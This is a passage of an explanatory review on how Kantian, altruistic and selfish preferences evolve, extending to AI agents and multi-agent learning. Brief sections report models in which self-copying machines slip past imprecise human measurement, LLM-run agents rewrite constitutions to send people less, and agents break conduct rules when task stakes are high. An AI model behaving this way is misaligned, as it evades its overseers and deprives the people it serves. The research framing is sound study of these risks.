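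A type is evolutionarily stable if it earns more than any other type in every equilibrium, provided the other type is rare enough. Alger and Weibull prove that *homo moralis* with κ = σ is stable against all types that behave differently from it. They call this type *homo hamiltonensis*, after the biologist William Hamilton, who showed that helping a relative can spread when the benefit multiplied by relatedness exceeds the cost. In the donation game, *homo hamiltonensis* follows nearly the same rule, with σ in place of relatedness.

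### Why newcomers can't earn more

Suppose the residents play x and the rare newcomers play y. Residents earn π(x, x), because they meet only each other. Newcomers meet a resident with probability 1 − σ and another newcomer with probability σ, so on average they earn

(1 − σ)·π(y, x) + σ·π(y, y).

This is what *homo moralis* with κ = σ maximises when its partner plays x. If the residents have that objective and x is their equilibrium strategy, no y gives a higher value than y = x, which gives π(x, x). Newcomers can therefore at best match the residents. If x is the residents' only best reply, newcomers who do anything else earn strictly less, and because payoffs change continuously, they still earn less when their share is small but positive.

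Conversely, if the residents' strategy does not maximise the expression, a newcomer would earn more by playing some other strategy, so a type that always plays that strategy can invade.

In the fishery described earlier, a fleet that catches x earns x(12 − total catch). With σ = 1/2, the best that a newcomer can do is:

| Residents' degree of morality | Residents catch | Residents earn | Newcomer's best catch | Newcomer earns |
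|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 | 3.33 | 16.67 |
| 1/2 | 3.43 | 17.63 | 3.43 | 17.63 |
| 1 | 3 | 18 | 3.5 | 18.38 |

Newcomers who show some restraint outcompete a selfish population because half the time they benefit from one another's restraint, while a fully Kantian population loses to newcomers who take a little more. Selection leads to the middle row even though everyone would earn more in the bottom row, so evolution in this model does not maximise the group's welfare.

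The theorem requires that payoffs and utilities be continuous and that the residents have a unique best reply to any strategy they might settle on. The reverse result applies to residents with a single equilibrium strategy, and it assumes that for every strategy there is a possible type committed to playing it. Alger and Weibull (2016) later extended the result to groups of any finite size.

When σ is 0, the newcomers' average payoff is π(y, x), which selfish residents already maximise. Selfishness is then stable, as Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo found in 2001 and Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya in 2007. A positive σ makes selfishness unstable in many games, but not all. If nobody's payoff depends on what others do, selfish players and moralists make the same choices. The same can happen in a Prisoner's Dilemma when σ is low. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defectors resist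 all newcomers if σ is at most 1/4. Between 1/4 and 2/3, moralists with κ = σ who can randomise cooperate with probability (4σ − 1)/(1 + σ), and above 2/3 they always cooperate.

### What determines σ

The simplest case is family. Suppose each child copies its preferences from one of its two parents, chosen at random. A child with a rare preference almost certainly has only one parent who holds it, and a full sibling copies that same parent half the time, so σ = 1/2. Half-siblings share only one parent. Half the time that is the parent with the rare preference, and the half-sibling then copies that parent half the time, so σ = 1/4. These values are the same whether children inherit the preference through genes or learn it at home.

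Learning values from outside the family lowers σ. In the working-paper version of their article, Alger and Weibull assume that each child copies a parent with probability ρ and otherwise copies a random adult. Two siblings share a rare preference through their family only if both copied the same parent, so σ = ρ²/2. If half of all children take their values from outside the family, σ between siblings falls from 1/2 to 1/8.

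Among unrelated people, σ depends on where new values start as well as on who meets whom. Alger and Weibull give the example of business students who form partnerships after graduation. A teacher changes the ethics course in one class of n students and influences μ of them on average. If graduates choose a classmate as their partner with probability p, then

σ = p·(μ − 1)/(n − 1).

If the course influences 40 students in a class of 100, and half of all partnerships are between classmates, σ is about 0.2. If it influenced only one student, σ would be 0 even if everyone chose a classmate, because that student would never meet anyone who shared the new values. Evolution therefore favours morality only when people tend to mix with similar people and the new preference appears in clusters.

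One person may also have different degrees of morality in different settings. According to the theory, someone would be quite moral with relatives at home and selfish with strangers in a market. If people can see which group a partner belongs to, selection favours no morality towards outsiders. In the business-school example, κ would be 0 with graduates of other classes and 39/99, or about 0.39, with former classmates.

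### Would altruists do just as well?

Two altruistic fleets with α = 1/2 also catch 3.43 each, so they resist newcomers exactly as well as the moralists do. The theorem excludes only types that behave differently from *homo moralis*. It would favour Kantian preferences over altruism only in games where the two types behave differently and the moralists earn more.

Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, looked for such games and concluded that moralists have no such advantage. In their main example, two players each choose an effort of at least 1, and a player who chooses x against y gets

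π(x, y) = a·(x^β + y^β)^(1/β) − x², where a = 2^(2 − 1/β).

The first term is a benefit to both players, and x² is what the player loses through their own effort. If both choose x, each gets 4x − x² whatever the value of β. At β = 1, the benefit depends on the sum of the two efforts. As β rises, it depends more on the larger effort, so a second hard worker adds less.

When both players choose effort x, a small increase by one player raises both players' payoffs at a rate of 2, but the added effort also reduces that player's own payoff at a rate of 2x. A moralist with κ = σ and an altruist with α = σ both give the partner's gain a weight of σ, so both choose the effort at which 2 + 2σ = 2x, which is x = 1 + σ. With σ = 1/2, they each choose 1.5 and earn 3.75.

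No other effort can be a symmetric equilibrium without randomisation for either type, but even this one is not always an equilibrium. For σ = 1/2, the outcome depends on β:

| β | Moralists | Altruists |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 2.72 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Between about 2.72 and 6.79 | 1.5 | No equilibrium |
| Above about 6.79 | No equilibrium | No equilibrium |

When β = 4 and the partner chooses an effort of 1.5, an altruist prefers dropping to the minimum of 1 (utility 5.79) over matching the partner (5.63), because the partner already supplies most of the benefit. A moralist prefers matching (3.75) over dropping (3.64), because it gives weight to what would happen if both players dropped to 1.

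The definition of stability requires newcomers to earn less in every equilibrium, a condition that holds automatically when there are no equilibria. Above 6.79, moralists therefore count as stable although the model assigns them no behaviour or payoff, and so do altruists. In the middle range, moralists count as stable against altruists only because the altruists have no equilibrium strategy. The partly moral rock-paper-scissors players described earlier would count as stable for the same reason.

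Alger and Weibull had noticed this possibility. Their working paper describes such a type as stable by "walk over" and suggests admitting only concave utility functions if the problem arises in practice, because these guarantee an equilibrium. In the effort game, however, that restriction would exclude the altruists in exactly the range where they differ from the moralists.

### Closing the loophole

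Akdeniz and colleagues instead let players randomise, which gives both types an equilibrium. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the designer must then choose whether a moralist imagines both players taking the same action or both using the same probabilities.

An earlier version of the critique, by Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, shows what is at stake in the limiting case where only the larger effort counts. A player then gets four times the larger effort minus the square of its own, and may choose any effort from 0 upwards. With σ = 1/2:

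| Residents | Efforts they choose | Payoff | Can newcomers earn more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moralists who universalize the effort | Spread evenly from 1 to 2 | 4.33 | Yes |
| Altruists | Spread evenly from 0 to 3 | 5 | No |
| Moralists who universalize the probabilities | Spread evenly from 0 to 3 | 5 | No |

Among the first group, newcomers who toss a coin between efforts of 1 and 2 earn 4.5, and rare altruists earn about 4.81. These resident moralists imagine their partner matching whatever effort they happen to pick, which would make one player's effort redundant. Players who randomise independently usually pick different efforts, so a wider spread of efforts gives a higher payoff than the moralists expect.

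The same thing happens in the running Prisoner's Dilemma example. At σ = 0.6, moralists who universalize actions all cooperate and earn 3 points each. Rare altruists with α = 0.6 cooperate about 79% of the time and earn 3.016. The altruists can invade because of the difference between the two objectives at this weight, which had seemed to favour the moralists.

Moralists who universalize probabilities can't be invaded in this way, but they also stop behaving differently. Akdeniz and colleagues prove that any equilibrium between two such moralists is also an equilibrium between altruists with α = σ. Earlier, the two objectives agreed about small changes and could disagree about large ones. Randomisation lets a player make any change small by making it only rarely. Suppose both players use the mixture μ and a moralist moves a little probability to action x. The value of that move depends on

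π(x, μ) + σ·π(μ, x),

which is the altruist's value for playing x. If an altruist could gain by switching to x, a moralist could gain by switching occasionally, and μ would not have been the moralist's equilibrium. In the running dilemma with σ = 1/2, both types have an equilibrium in which they cooperate with probability 2/3.

The pattern is similar when a random device assigns the two players different roles. In the game where only the larger effort counts, altruists with α = 1/2 can then settle on efforts of 3 and 0, for an average payoff of 7.5. Moralists who universalize each role's effort separately can settle on 2 and 1, for an average of 5.5, while rare altruists among these moralists average 6.5. The moralist who chooses 1 adds nothing to the benefit, like the Kantian bystander who makes a second ambulance call. Moralists who universalize a complete plan for both roles can also settle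 on 3 and 0.

Only the first kind of moralist loses to altruists. Alger and Weibull use the second kind when they discuss randomisation or roles, because their article treats a strategy in those cases as a set of probabilities or a complete plan. The second kind's close resemblance to an altruist is therefore more damaging to their case than the first kind's loss.

Every equilibrium of these moralists is also an equilibrium of altruists, but altruists can still have others. In the data-format game, altruists can get stuck with the old format, which is worth 1 to each of them, when the new one is worth 2. Rare newcomers who use the new format earn 2σ against the residents' 1, so they invade once σ exceeds 1/2. Moralists with κ = σ would already have switched. If they replace the altruists, they settle on the new format, but altruists could have sustained that format too. Selection here favours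 the better format, and Kantian preferences have an advantage only because they rule out the worse one.

The theorem is stronger evidence about which behaviour resists invasion than about the motive behind it. If σ is fixed and types are hidden, a stable population has to play a strategy x for which choosing y = x maximises (1 − σ)·π(y, x) + σ·π(y, y). A partly Kantian agent does this by design, but altruists or agents committed to playing x can behave the same way.

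Akdeniz and colleagues also raised two technical objections in the 2020 version of their critique. The first uses the effort game with β = 4, where newcomers who are indifferent between 1.45 and 1.55 choose each with equal probability and earn 3.7512 against the moralists' 3.75. They presented this as a counterexample to the theorem, but the theorem covers only equilibria in which each type plays a single element of the strategy set, and in the 2023 version they no longer dispute that it holds as stated. The second objection concerns newcomers whom the theorem exempts because they act like the residents when vanishingly rare. In a game where only the smaller effort counts, Akdeniz and colleagues construct such a type, which begins to act differently once its share ε is above zero. It then earns ε²/4 more than the residents, a tiny advantage but enough for the type to grow.

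### When players can see each other's preferences

Hidden types matter because a visible preference can change what the other player does. If a fleet is known to be aggressive, its rival may hold back. Alger and Weibull cite a large literature, including work by Helmut Bester and Werner Güth on altruism, in which selection favours preferences other than self-interest when players know each other's types. This can happen even when σ is 0. The working paper describes a result by Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel as particularly general.

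In the fishery, a fleet can earn more by being spiteful if its rival knows about it. Suppose one fleet gives its rival's earnings a weight of −0.5, and its selfish rival knows this. The spiteful fleet catches 5.14, the selfish one cuts back to 3.43, and the spiteful fleet earns 17.6, compared with 16 if both were selfish. A fleet with a weight of +0.5 would earn only 11.5, because its rival would catch more. If the rival doesn't know the other fleet is spiteful and keeps catching 4, the spiteful fleet catches 5 and earns 15, less than the 16 it would earn by being selfish.

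Being visible helps altruism spread when one player's effort makes the other's more worthwhile. Suppose a player earns x + xy − x² when it puts x into a joint project and its partner puts in y. Two selfish players each put in 1 and earn 1. If one of them is a known altruist with α = 0.5, it puts in 1.4, its partner responds with 1.2, and the altruist earns 1.12. Its partner earns more, 1.44, but when altruists are rare most selfish players meet each other and earn 1, so altruism spreads. If the partner doesn't notice the altruism and keeps putting in 1, the altruist puts in 1.25 and earns only 0.94.

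In both examples the unusual preference works as a commitment. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) likewise conclude in *Appendix to The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* that commitment can either advance the common good or work against it. When types are visible, the preference that spreads depends on the game and cannot be determined from σ alone. Programs that can read each other's code would be closer to this case than to the theorem's.

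Humans may be closer to the case of visible preferences too. Akdeniz and colleagues point out that people are better than other animals at working out what others want, which fits poorly with a theory that explains human morality by hidden preferences. People also behave morally towards unrelated strangers. Cultural learning could produce some assortativity among unrelated people, as in the business-school example, but it wouldn't explain moral behaviour in interactions where σ is 0.

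### When matching evolves too

The theorem treats σ as a fixed feature of the environment, but a tendency to seek out one's own kind may be inherited or learned. Newton (2014), in *The preferences of Homo Moralis are unstable under evolving assortativity*, finds that the theorem fails when σ can evolve. Behaviour then becomes unstable if it is not a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs or if it is Pareto-inefficient.

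In the Prisoner's Dilemma, no behaviour can resist both newcomers who meet only each other and newcomers who meet partners at random. Defectors earn 1 point per meeting, so newcomers who cooperate and meet only each other do better, earning 3. If everyone cooperates, they earn 3, but rare newcomers who defect and meet partners at random earn almost 5. This happens because mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium and is inefficient. In the data-format game, the new format can resist both kinds of newcomer, and selfish players, altruists and moralists can all sustain it.

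Newton's result relies on newcomers being able to change whom they meet. Alger, Weibull and Lehmann (2020), in *Evolution of preferences in structured populations*, suggest reading Newton's model as one in which individuals can migrate between groups without penalty. If migration carries a penalty, as they argue it does in essentially all natural populations, some relatedness between neighbours remains. The result is therefore most worrying where individuals can easily sort themselves by type.

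### When neighbours also compete

Alger and colleagues derive assortativity from the structure of a population instead of assuming it. Their model has infinitely many islands, each with room for n adults. The adults on an island play a game with one another, and their payoffs affect their own survival and how many offspring they have. Some offspring migrate, and the rest compete for places at home. Because some stay, neighbours often have a recent ancestor in common. The average proportion of neighbours who do is their relatedness, r. If all offspring migrate or groups become infinitely large, r falls to 0.

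The same conditions that make neighbours related also make them rivals. If an individual helps a neighbour, the neighbour's additional offspring may take places that its own would have had. The earlier theorem leaves this out by treating material payoff and reproductive success as the same thing. Alger and colleagues measure the rivalry by λ, the reproductive harm from a neighbour's gain relative to the harm from an equal loss of one's own. With two adults per island, selection makes individuals behave, for small changes, as if they had a degree of morality

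κ = (r − λ)/(1 − λr).

For r = 1/2, this gives:

| Effect of a neighbour's gain | λ | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Very harmful | 0.75 | −0.4 |
| Harmful | 0.5 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0.5 |
| Helpful | −0.5 | 0.8 |

κ equals relatedness, as in the original theorem, only in the third row. When λ = r, competition cancels the effect of relatedness and individuals act selfishly. When λ exceeds r, they will accept a loss to make a neighbour worse off.

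When groups are at war, people can benefit from a neighbour's gain, because a richer group may be more likely to survive an attack. In the model, a greater risk of conflict between groups therefore makes people kinder to members of their own group. Cultural transmission can make them less kind, because people who pass on their values by persuasion compete with their neighbours for converts.

When a game has only a small effect on reproduction, Alger and colleagues can describe in more detail which preferences resist invasion. For two players, the objective combines the player's own payoff, the payoff it would get if both acted alike (the Kantian part), and a comparison between its own payoff and its neighbour's. The comparison depends on a parameter λ and expresses envy when λ is positive and altruism when λ is negative. It disappears only when λ is 0, which in their model happens at one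 intermediate risk of war. The Kantian part has weight (1 − λ)r, where r is the relatedness between neighbours, so it remains whenever neighbours are related and λ is below 1, usually alongside some envy or altruism.

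## Can such agents hold their own among agents that are built differently?

The evolutionary case for partly Kantian agents relies on agents of the same type meeting more often than chance. A software agent that deals with any agent it meets can't assume this. In the running dilemma, an agent that always cooperates earns 0 against a defector, which earns 5. If a fifth of its partners are defectors and the rest cooperate, it averages 2.4 points per meeting, while a defector facing the same partners averages 4.2. The defector's average is at least 1 point higher for any mix of cooperators and defectors.

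A designer can't solve this by adjusting the weight. In the running dilemma, any α or κ high enough to make an agent cooperate with a cooperator also makes it cooperate with a defector. The agent needs some way to treat the two differently.

### Cooperating only with suitable partners

One option is to make an agent's objective depend on its partner's. For example, the agent could count the payoffs of agents with the same objective in full and ignore everyone else's. It would then earn 3 with its own kind and 1 against a defector, which would also get 1. The economist David Levine modelled people similarly in 1998, with preferences that depend on the other person's type. An agent with this kind of objective has to know its partner's objective, which a friendly message doesn't establish.

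*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) requires less information than earlier proposals, which let programs read each other's source code. Rivals can rarely do that. In the 2022 paper, each agent sees only one number, which measures how different the two agents' decision rules are. This number might come from a mediator or from evidence that both agents share a code base.

The main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each owner chooses a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the difference it perceives is no greater than the threshold. The perceived difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. Suppose one owner lowers its threshold to 0.9. Its own agent now cooperates 80% of the time and the other agent 90%. The owner gains 0.2 points from its own agent's defections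 but loses 0.3 from the other agent's, so it ends up worse off. A Kantian agent imagines that others will act as it does, and a similarity test makes this partly true, because an agent that defects more will meet more defection.

The same test fails in the running dilemma, where the temptation payoff is 5, because an owner that lowers its threshold to 0.9 averages 3.08 points instead of 3. Cooperation becomes an equilibrium again if the measure counts the gap between thresholds twice, since the other agent then reacts more strongly to a small change. How sensitive the test must be therefore depends on the payoffs.

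Even a good test leaves mutual defection as an equilibrium. With a suitable measure of difference, two agents can also sustain lopsided outcomes, as long as each gets at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. Cooperation is also hard to learn. Two randomly initialized neural networks that took turns learning best replies generally ended up defecting. They reached partial cooperation when the researchers first trained them to cooperate with copies of themselves and to play best replies against randomly generated partners.

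Agents that meet repeatedly need less to hold their own, because they can watch what their partners do. An agent might cooperate until its partner defects and then switch to its selfish best reply. Over ten rounds of the running dilemma, it would get 9 points against a constant defector, which would get 14. An unconditional cooperator would get nothing and the defector 50. Kant-Q, a learning algorithm discussed in the next section, is also weak against defectors. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, switching to a best reply is grim trigger. Some altruists won't carry it out, so the switch has to override their altruistic objective.

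An agent that punishes a rival by switching to its selfish best reply loses less than if it used the harshest available punishment. In the fishery, a fleet could wipe out an overfishing rival's earnings by catching 12 units itself, but it would then earn nothing too. If it switches to its best reply instead, each fleet ends up catching 4 units and earning 16. This still deters a rival from overfishing if it values next season's earnings at more than about 53% of this season's, because it would gain 2.25 once and then lose 2 every season after that.

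| Remedy | What the agent must observe | Points per round against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional objective | The partner's objective | 1 |
| Similarity test | A reliable measure of how alike the two decision rules are | 1 |
| Retaliation, then best reply | The partner's past actions | 0 once, then 1 |

### Choosing an objective for others to see

If others can see an agent's objective, its owner has a reason to choose that objective for its effect on their behavior. Economists call this strategic delegation. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) studies players who hire delegates under contracts that everyone can see. It shows that any Pareto-efficient outcome of the original game can become the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with delegates.

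Suppose two owners in the running dilemma can each install a selfish agent or a conditional one, which cooperates only with agents like itself. If both choose the conditional agent, each gets 3 points. Every other combination gives each owner 1, so neither does worse by choosing the conditional agent. If objectives are hidden, however, an owner can install a selfish agent, let the other owner believe it is conditional, and get 5. The other owner should expect this, so both face the original dilemma again.

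Visible objectives can also make both owners worse off. In the fishery, a fleet known to be spiteful earned more than a selfish one because its rival held back, but the rival's owner can make its fleet spiteful too. Suppose each owner chooses the weight its fleet gives the other's earnings. A fleet with weight a catches (12 − (1 + a)y)/2 when the other catches y. A rival with weight −1/3 responds to a catch of x by catching 6 − x/3, so the first owner earns x(6 − 2x/3). This is highest at x = 4.5, and the first owner gets that catch by also choosing a weight of −1/3. Both owners therefore settle on −1/3 and earn 13.5 each, whereas two selfish fleets would earn 16 each. Whether delegation helps thus depends on which contracts the owners can write.

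The advantage of distorting an objective usually disappears if the rival can't see the objective, as it did for the fleet whose spite was hidden. But *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) showed that hidden delegation can still help, depending on whether the owner gives the delegate incentives or instructions, whether play might be repeated, and how likely others are to find out.

AI agents could be easier to inspect than human delegates, but current standards for identifying them provide too little information. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, cite the Agent2Agent protocol, which requires an agent to publish a card that lists its provider, version and capabilities but doesn't certify how it will behave.

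### Who decides which agents spread?

People and firms copy, adopt or drop AI agents according to their results, so an agent that does badly against others may disappear. Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition may favour systems with fewer moral constraints, since these can behave responsibly when it benefits them and can also take advantageous actions that more constrained systems would rule out. *The Selfish Machine* replies that people with foresight do the selecting and may prefer docile and obedient systems, as they do when they domesticate animals. It agrees with Hendrycks that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous.

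An agent that stays in the population despite losing can even help others to cooperate. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews models in which a small fraction of hard-coded unconditional cooperators is enough to stabilise cooperation in a population that adapts around them. How much they help depends on how strongly selection acts on the rest of the population. A public body could afford to run such agents at a loss, but a company whose customers compare results probably couldn't.

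### When agents spread on their own

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) model machines whose software divides their output between goods for people and copies of themselves. An efficient machine makes one replacement and devotes the rest of its output to goods. Firms control each machine's electricity and respond to market prices, so they select machines indirectly. A machine's survival depends on how many copies it leaves.

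If buyers know exactly what software each machine runs, they can refuse to pay for machines that copy themselves too much. Firms then give those machines little electricity, and the machines die out. But if buyers' information is even slightly imperfect, the only stable outcome is that machines make nothing but machines and people consume nothing.

This happens because small deviations are hard to detect. Suppose buyers measure how many copies a machine made, with an error of up to 0.1 either way, and small errors are more common than large ones (a triangular distribution). They scrap all the copies whenever the reading is too high to have come from an efficient machine. A machine that makes 1.05 copies gets caught 12.5% of the time, leaves 0.92 surviving copies on average and dies out. One that makes 1.01 copies gets caught 0.5% of the time, leaves 1.005 on average and spreads. More precise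 measurement shrinks the deviations that can spread but never eliminates them.

The machines never play a game with one another, so assortative matching could not help the efficient ones. Information matters much more than matching. Buyers in the model judge a machine only by its maker's measured output. If they could combine the records of a whole line of machines, a persistent excess of 1% would be much easier to spot.

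Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, removes human control entirely and asks whether agents could police one another. In the model, half the agents grow barley and half grow hops. Each round, every barley farmer meets a random hops farmer, and if both agree to trade, each gets beer. Each agent then decides how much beer to send to people and how much to invest in expansion. Some farms die each round, and the survivors win the vacant ones in proportion to their investment. A new farm inherits the winner's "constitution", a short list of written principles. Competition between agents therefore determines which constitutions spread, and it favors agents that invest more beer and send less to people.

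Simple altruists, who share and trade with everyone, don't last, because selfish agents expand twice as fast as altruists who give away half their beer. Enforcers, who share but refuse to trade with anyone who doesn't share, can keep selfish newcomers out. However, altruists who share without enforcing do just as well among enforcers, so their numbers can drift up, and selfish agents can then trade with them. Adding a rule against trading with non-enforcers leaves the same problem, because agents can drop whichever rule was added last without penalty.

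Recursive norm enforcers close this gap by refusing to trade with any partner whose rules are laxer than their own, and this refusal is itself one of the rules a partner must follow. Rare selfish newcomers can then trade only with each other. If enforcers give away half their beer, they outgrow the newcomers as long as the newcomers make up less than a third of the population. Chassang proves that a population of recursive enforcers is evolutionarily stable in this sense, while populations of simple altruists or of enforcers with a finite number of levels are not.

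The result covers only a single small invasion of a very large population. In a small population with continual mutation, chance will sometimes push the selfish share above a third, and the selfish agents then take over. The enforcers can return only if their own share exceeds two thirds. With ten farms and half the beer shared, a population of these two types spends only about 0.2% of its time under enforcement in the long run, even if mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions.

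Chassang proposes pragmatic enforcement as a remedy. When pragmatic enforcers are in a minority, they share nothing and trade with everyone, so selfish agents have no advantage over them. They start sharing, and refusing to trade with other types, only when they have a large enough majority. If the thresholds are suitable and mutations are rare, the whole population consists of pragmatic enforcers who share for at least half the time. In this version, people get nothing from these agents whenever the agents are in a minority.

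Chassang also simulated the economy with a language model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, making the decisions. There were 100 farms, and each run lasted 100 rounds. After every round, the model revised each farm's constitution in light of recent results. It also had a 25% chance of rewriting one principle from scratch. All four starting constitutions told agents to send people at least half their beer, although the pragmatic one allowed 30% when the partner had made no such commitment. The results are averages over ten runs:

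| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to people | Total beer sent to people | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Recursive norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

The order matches the theory, and the smaller model Qwen3-8B produced the same order. But sharing declined under every constitution, and for the first three it averaged only about 6% over the last 20 rounds. Recursive enforcers sent people a larger share than ordinary enforcers did but hardly any more beer, because their refusals reduced production. The rules were under heavy pressure in these runs, because constitutions changed very quickly and a revision can weaken a principle in many more ways than it can restore one. None of the four rules lasted, so the simulations show only which ones last longer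 under such pressure.

Farmers in Chassang's model meet at random but can refuse to trade, which makes the trades assortative. Enforcers who turn everyone else away trade only with each other. If agents had to trade with whomever they met, selfish ones would always expand faster. To refuse selectively, agents must be able to see each other's constitutions, and Chassang acknowledges that it may be hard to verify that an agent follows its published principles.

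Assortment alone would not lead agents to share with people. In the theorem where selection favours κ = σ, restraint spreads because other agents with the same preference benefit from it. Beer sent to people benefits no agent, and a closed group that kept all its beer would grow twice as fast as one that gave half away. Kantian preferences don't help either, because an agent that considered how much beer it would have if every agent did the same would also keep its beer.

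### When people choose the agents

In Ao and Wu's model, people choose which AI acts for them, and their choices gradually change the population of users. A "moral AI" can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI leaves its user free to cooperate or defect. Some users are selfish, and others are conditional cooperators, who like mutual cooperation for its own sake but don't want to be exploited. Users meet at random and can see each other's choice of AI but not each other's preferences.

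Ao and Wu illustrate the model with the payoffs of the running dilemma, and they value a conditional cooperator's satisfaction from mutual cooperation at 3 extra points. Such a user then cooperates only if the partner is at least 50% likely to do so. Suppose 40% of users are conditional cooperators. Without moral AI, they can't identify one another, so everyone defects and gets 1 point. Once moral AI is available, 70% of them adopt it. The other conditional cooperators see this and cooperate with them, while selfish users exploit them. The average material payoffs are:

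| User | Points |
|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator with moral AI | 1.20 |
| Conditional cooperator with unconstrained AI | 1.56 |
| Selfish user with unconstrained AI | 2.12 |

Everyone earns more than before, but selfish users gain most. Adopters accept earning less than selfish users because they value the cooperation itself. Ao and Wu call the technology "self-liquidating". If preferences with higher material payoffs become more common over time, the share of conditional cooperators falls from 40% towards 1/6, at which point nobody uses moral AI and everyone defects again.

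Users choose an AI according to what they value, and material payoffs then determine which kinds of user become more common. This second process may be slow, which would give developers time to change the product. Visibility also has a disadvantage. If users notice a partner's AI only half the time, moral AI loses its appeal sooner, and the decline stops when a third of users are still conditional cooperators.

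The result depends heavily on matching. With random matching and hidden preferences, σ is 0, and selection already tends to favour selfishness. If users can refuse a partner after seeing the partner's AI, then in one equilibrium everyone adopts moral AI and refuses users of unconstrained AI. Everyone then earns 3 points and selection stops, but in other equilibria selfish users still do better. The result also depends on the moral AI cooperating unconditionally. Selfish users could not exploit an AI that cooperated only with copies of itself and otherwise defected, and in the example above they too would gain by adopting it.

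*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies selection by the people or automated scorers who judge an agent's work. Copies of an agent choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation, the environment rewards one of these choices, and only the copies that made that choice leave successors.

Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in 20%, and that each rewarded copy leaves two successors while unrewarded copies leave none. If every copy chooses the task, the line dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. A line that sends a share f of its copies to the task grows by a factor of 2f when the task is rewarded and 2(1 − f) when the rule is rewarded. Its long-run growth is highest at f = 0.8, at about 21% per generation, compared with about 5% at f = 0.95. Selection therefore favours the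 mixture, even though an individual copy would succeed more often by always choosing the task (80% of the time instead of 68%).

These copies never interact, so matching is irrelevant. The result depends on the assumption that they all face the same reward in each generation. If each copy had its own customer with independent demands, always choosing the task would be best for the line as well. If the reward is common to all copies in half of the generations, the best share is 0.88.

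Brennan and colleagues also identify a weakness in fixed weights that applies to partial altruism. An agent that trades a rule off against its task at a fixed rate will break the rule if the task is valuable enough. In their main example, people never reward breaking the rule when the conduct stakes are 2.5, but an agent with the best-fitting fixed weights breaks it more often than not once the task stakes exceed 3.4. Similarly, a partial altruist with a fixed α will accept any harm to its partner if its own gain is large enough.

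An agent that instead learns from experience how often people reward each choice avoids this problem, but later training can undo what it learned. Suppose people reward the agent 100 times for following the rule in some situation, and it then trains in an environment that rewards only the task. It takes about 100 further experiences before the agent chooses the task at least half the time, but it has a better than even chance of breaking the rule at least once by the twelfth. In experiments, a small neural network that kept training on its entire history broke the rule about 12% of the time after 21 task-only experiences per situation. Small networks trained only on the latest observation broke it more than 97% of the time after three or four.

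## What happened when reinforcement learners were given these objectives?

The players in most of the models above know the game, but a reinforcement learner has to discover it by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, acts and receives a number called the reward. It then adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to collect more reward over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment at once, so each agent's surroundings keep changing as the others learn.

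### Mixing rewards

A designer can turn a reinforcement learner into a partial altruist without changing the learning algorithm, by adding α times the other agents' rewards to its own reward at each step.

Mixing makes the reward noisier. If seven agents' rewards vary independently and by the same amount, the mixed reward has 1 + 6α² times the variance of an agent's own reward, which is 3.9 times at α = 0.7 and 7 times at α = 1. Much of this variation has nothing to do with what the agent just did, so the agent needs more experience to learn which of its actions helped.

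A group of learners can do badly even with a good objective, because the agents may never find the behaviour it favours. The results of an experiment that compares objectives therefore also depend on how easy each objective is to learn.

### One prosocial agent in a stag hunt

In a Stag Hunt, two players get a high payoff if they hunt together, but a player who hunts alone gets a low one. Foraging gives a moderate payoff whatever the partner does. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) gave each player 2 for hunting together and 1 for foraging, and varied the payoff for hunting alone. If that payoff is −2, a selfish player hunts only if it thinks its partner is at least 75% likely to hunt. A player that counts both players' rewards equally needs only 37.5%, because foraging while the partner hunts would leave the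 partner with −2. Altruism makes a difference here because a mismatch hurts only the hunter, whereas in the data-format game a mismatch gave both players the same payoff.

Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that in two-player games of this kind, making either player more prosocial enlarges the range of starting beliefs from which learning leads to joint hunting. Their experiments did not test partial altruism, because they compared only selfish agents with agents that weigh both rewards equally (α = 1). In pairs, making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial. A designer who controls only one agent and cares only about that agent's reward may therefore gain by making it prosocial, because the partner learns to hunt too.

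With five players, the effect depended on who interacted with whom. When four agents each played only with a central one, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that everyone would hunt. When all five played with one another, a single prosocial agent had little influence. In another game, each player chose an effort level, and the lowest one determined the project's success. Coordination remained poor even when all five agents were prosocial. As in the data-format game, concern for the others gives an agent no reason to go first, because raising its effort alone doesn't raise the minimum.

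Peysakhovich and Lerer also tested games in which two agents move around a small grid. In one, either agent could pick a young plant for 1 point or let it mature, after which picking it gave both agents 2 points. Making one agent prosocial helped in this game, because once one agent waits, the other easily learns to wait. It helped little in a grid version of the Stag Hunt, where the stag chases the nearer agent. Early in training, that agent usually ran into the stag while its partner was elsewhere, so it learned to avoid the stag. Both games reward coordination, but agents exploring at random discover it much more easily in the first.

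Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a selfish agent does better if the partner doesn't adapt.

### Populations with different preferences

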